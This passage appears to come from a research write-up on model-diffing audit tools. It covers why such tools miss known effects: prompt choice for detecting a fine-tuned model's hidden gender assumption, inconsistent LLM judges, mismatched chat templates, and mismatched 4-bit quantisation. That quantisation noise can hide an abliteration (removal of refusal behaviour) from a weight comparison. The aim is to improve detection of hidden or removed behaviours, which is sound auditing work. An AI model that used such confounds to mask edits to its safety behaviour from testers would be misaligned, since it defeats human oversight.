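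The share of known effects that a tool finds depends heavily on the prompts. When Kempf and colleagues investigated the missed assumption about gender, they judged only 57 of their 1,000 prompts well suited to revealing it. Even on those, 200 new answers per prompt from each model showed no significant difference between the models, though the fine-tuned model did reveal the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. Testers should therefore confirm that an effect appears on the tool's prompts before counting its absence from the report as a failure.

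The language models used as judges also need checking. One judge that Kempf and colleagues used labelled an answer containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but labelled another answer with the same phrase as neutral. The two identical copies of Gemma 4 E4B would also be a useful control for this.

### Outdated chat templates

An abliterated model's answers can differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to the weights. Fafuła discovered this after running the abliterated Gemma for the first time. Chat models come with a template, a small file that turns a list of messages into the text the model receives. huihui-ai's upload contained an older template than the original model's, which wrapped the instructions at the start of the prompt in brackets and programming syntax and put codes where the line breaks should have been.

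The two models had answered different prompts because the abliterated one came with a different template. Fafuła discarded the run, collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template, and then checked that the prompts matched token for token. The abliterated Qwen also came with a different template, but it produced the same text for this task, so different template files don't always produce different prompts.

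A template error affects every comparison that runs the models. For an output-based tool, the change in wording can alter the answers. For an activation-based tool, h′ − h no longer measures only the edit, because h and h′ come from different text. The extra tokens also shift the positions of all later tokens, so the tool may subtract activations at positions that don't correspond. Crosscoders could be particularly vulnerable, since many of the chat-specific features found in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on template tokens.

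Subtracting the weights avoids these problems because the calculation never uses the template. For the other methods, the safest approach is to convert each prompt to tokens once and give both models the same sequence. If a tester has already collected answers with two templates, running the original model with both will show how much of the difference comes from the template alone.

### Mismatched quantisation

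Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Before the main study, Fafuła ran a pilot on 4-bit copies of an original and an abliterated model, each compressed with a different program. The pilot seemed to show that abliteration removed doubt. In the full-precision models, only the loss of uncertainty words still supported that finding, and Gemma's stated confidence fell.

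The pilot's decisions were also much less stable. Five repetitions of the same case disagreed 45% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% in the main study. Fafuła attributes this to both the 4-bit arithmetic and a more complicated prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to quantisation alone.

This confound does affect a weight comparison, because quantisation changes the stored weights. If a matrix's entries follow a bell curve, the calculated change from a 4-bit format with a separate scale for every 16 weights is about 10% of the matrix's norm. If two programs quantise the matrix with unrelated errors, their results differ by about 14%, which is roughly nine times the change made by an ordinary abliteration at a width of 3,840.

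The edit would still be recoverable if the errors had no preferred direction. By the formulas for unstructured training updates, the top-direction share would fall to about 1%, but the cosine between u₁ and r would be 0.99. A tester who relied on the share would miss the abliteration, but could find it by examining u₁ and applying the row test. Errors with their own pattern could be harder to separate from the edit.

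The pilot's format also rounded activations to four bits while the model ran. This error isn't in the weights, so it affects only activation and output comparisons. Testers can avoid both kinds of rounding error by using each model's 16-bit files, and they should publish the precision and template settings with their results. DreamFast reports these settings for the Gemma 4 E4B comparison, which used unquantised 16-bit weights and turned thinking mode off for tests that score fixed answers and on for tests in which the model writes its own answers.
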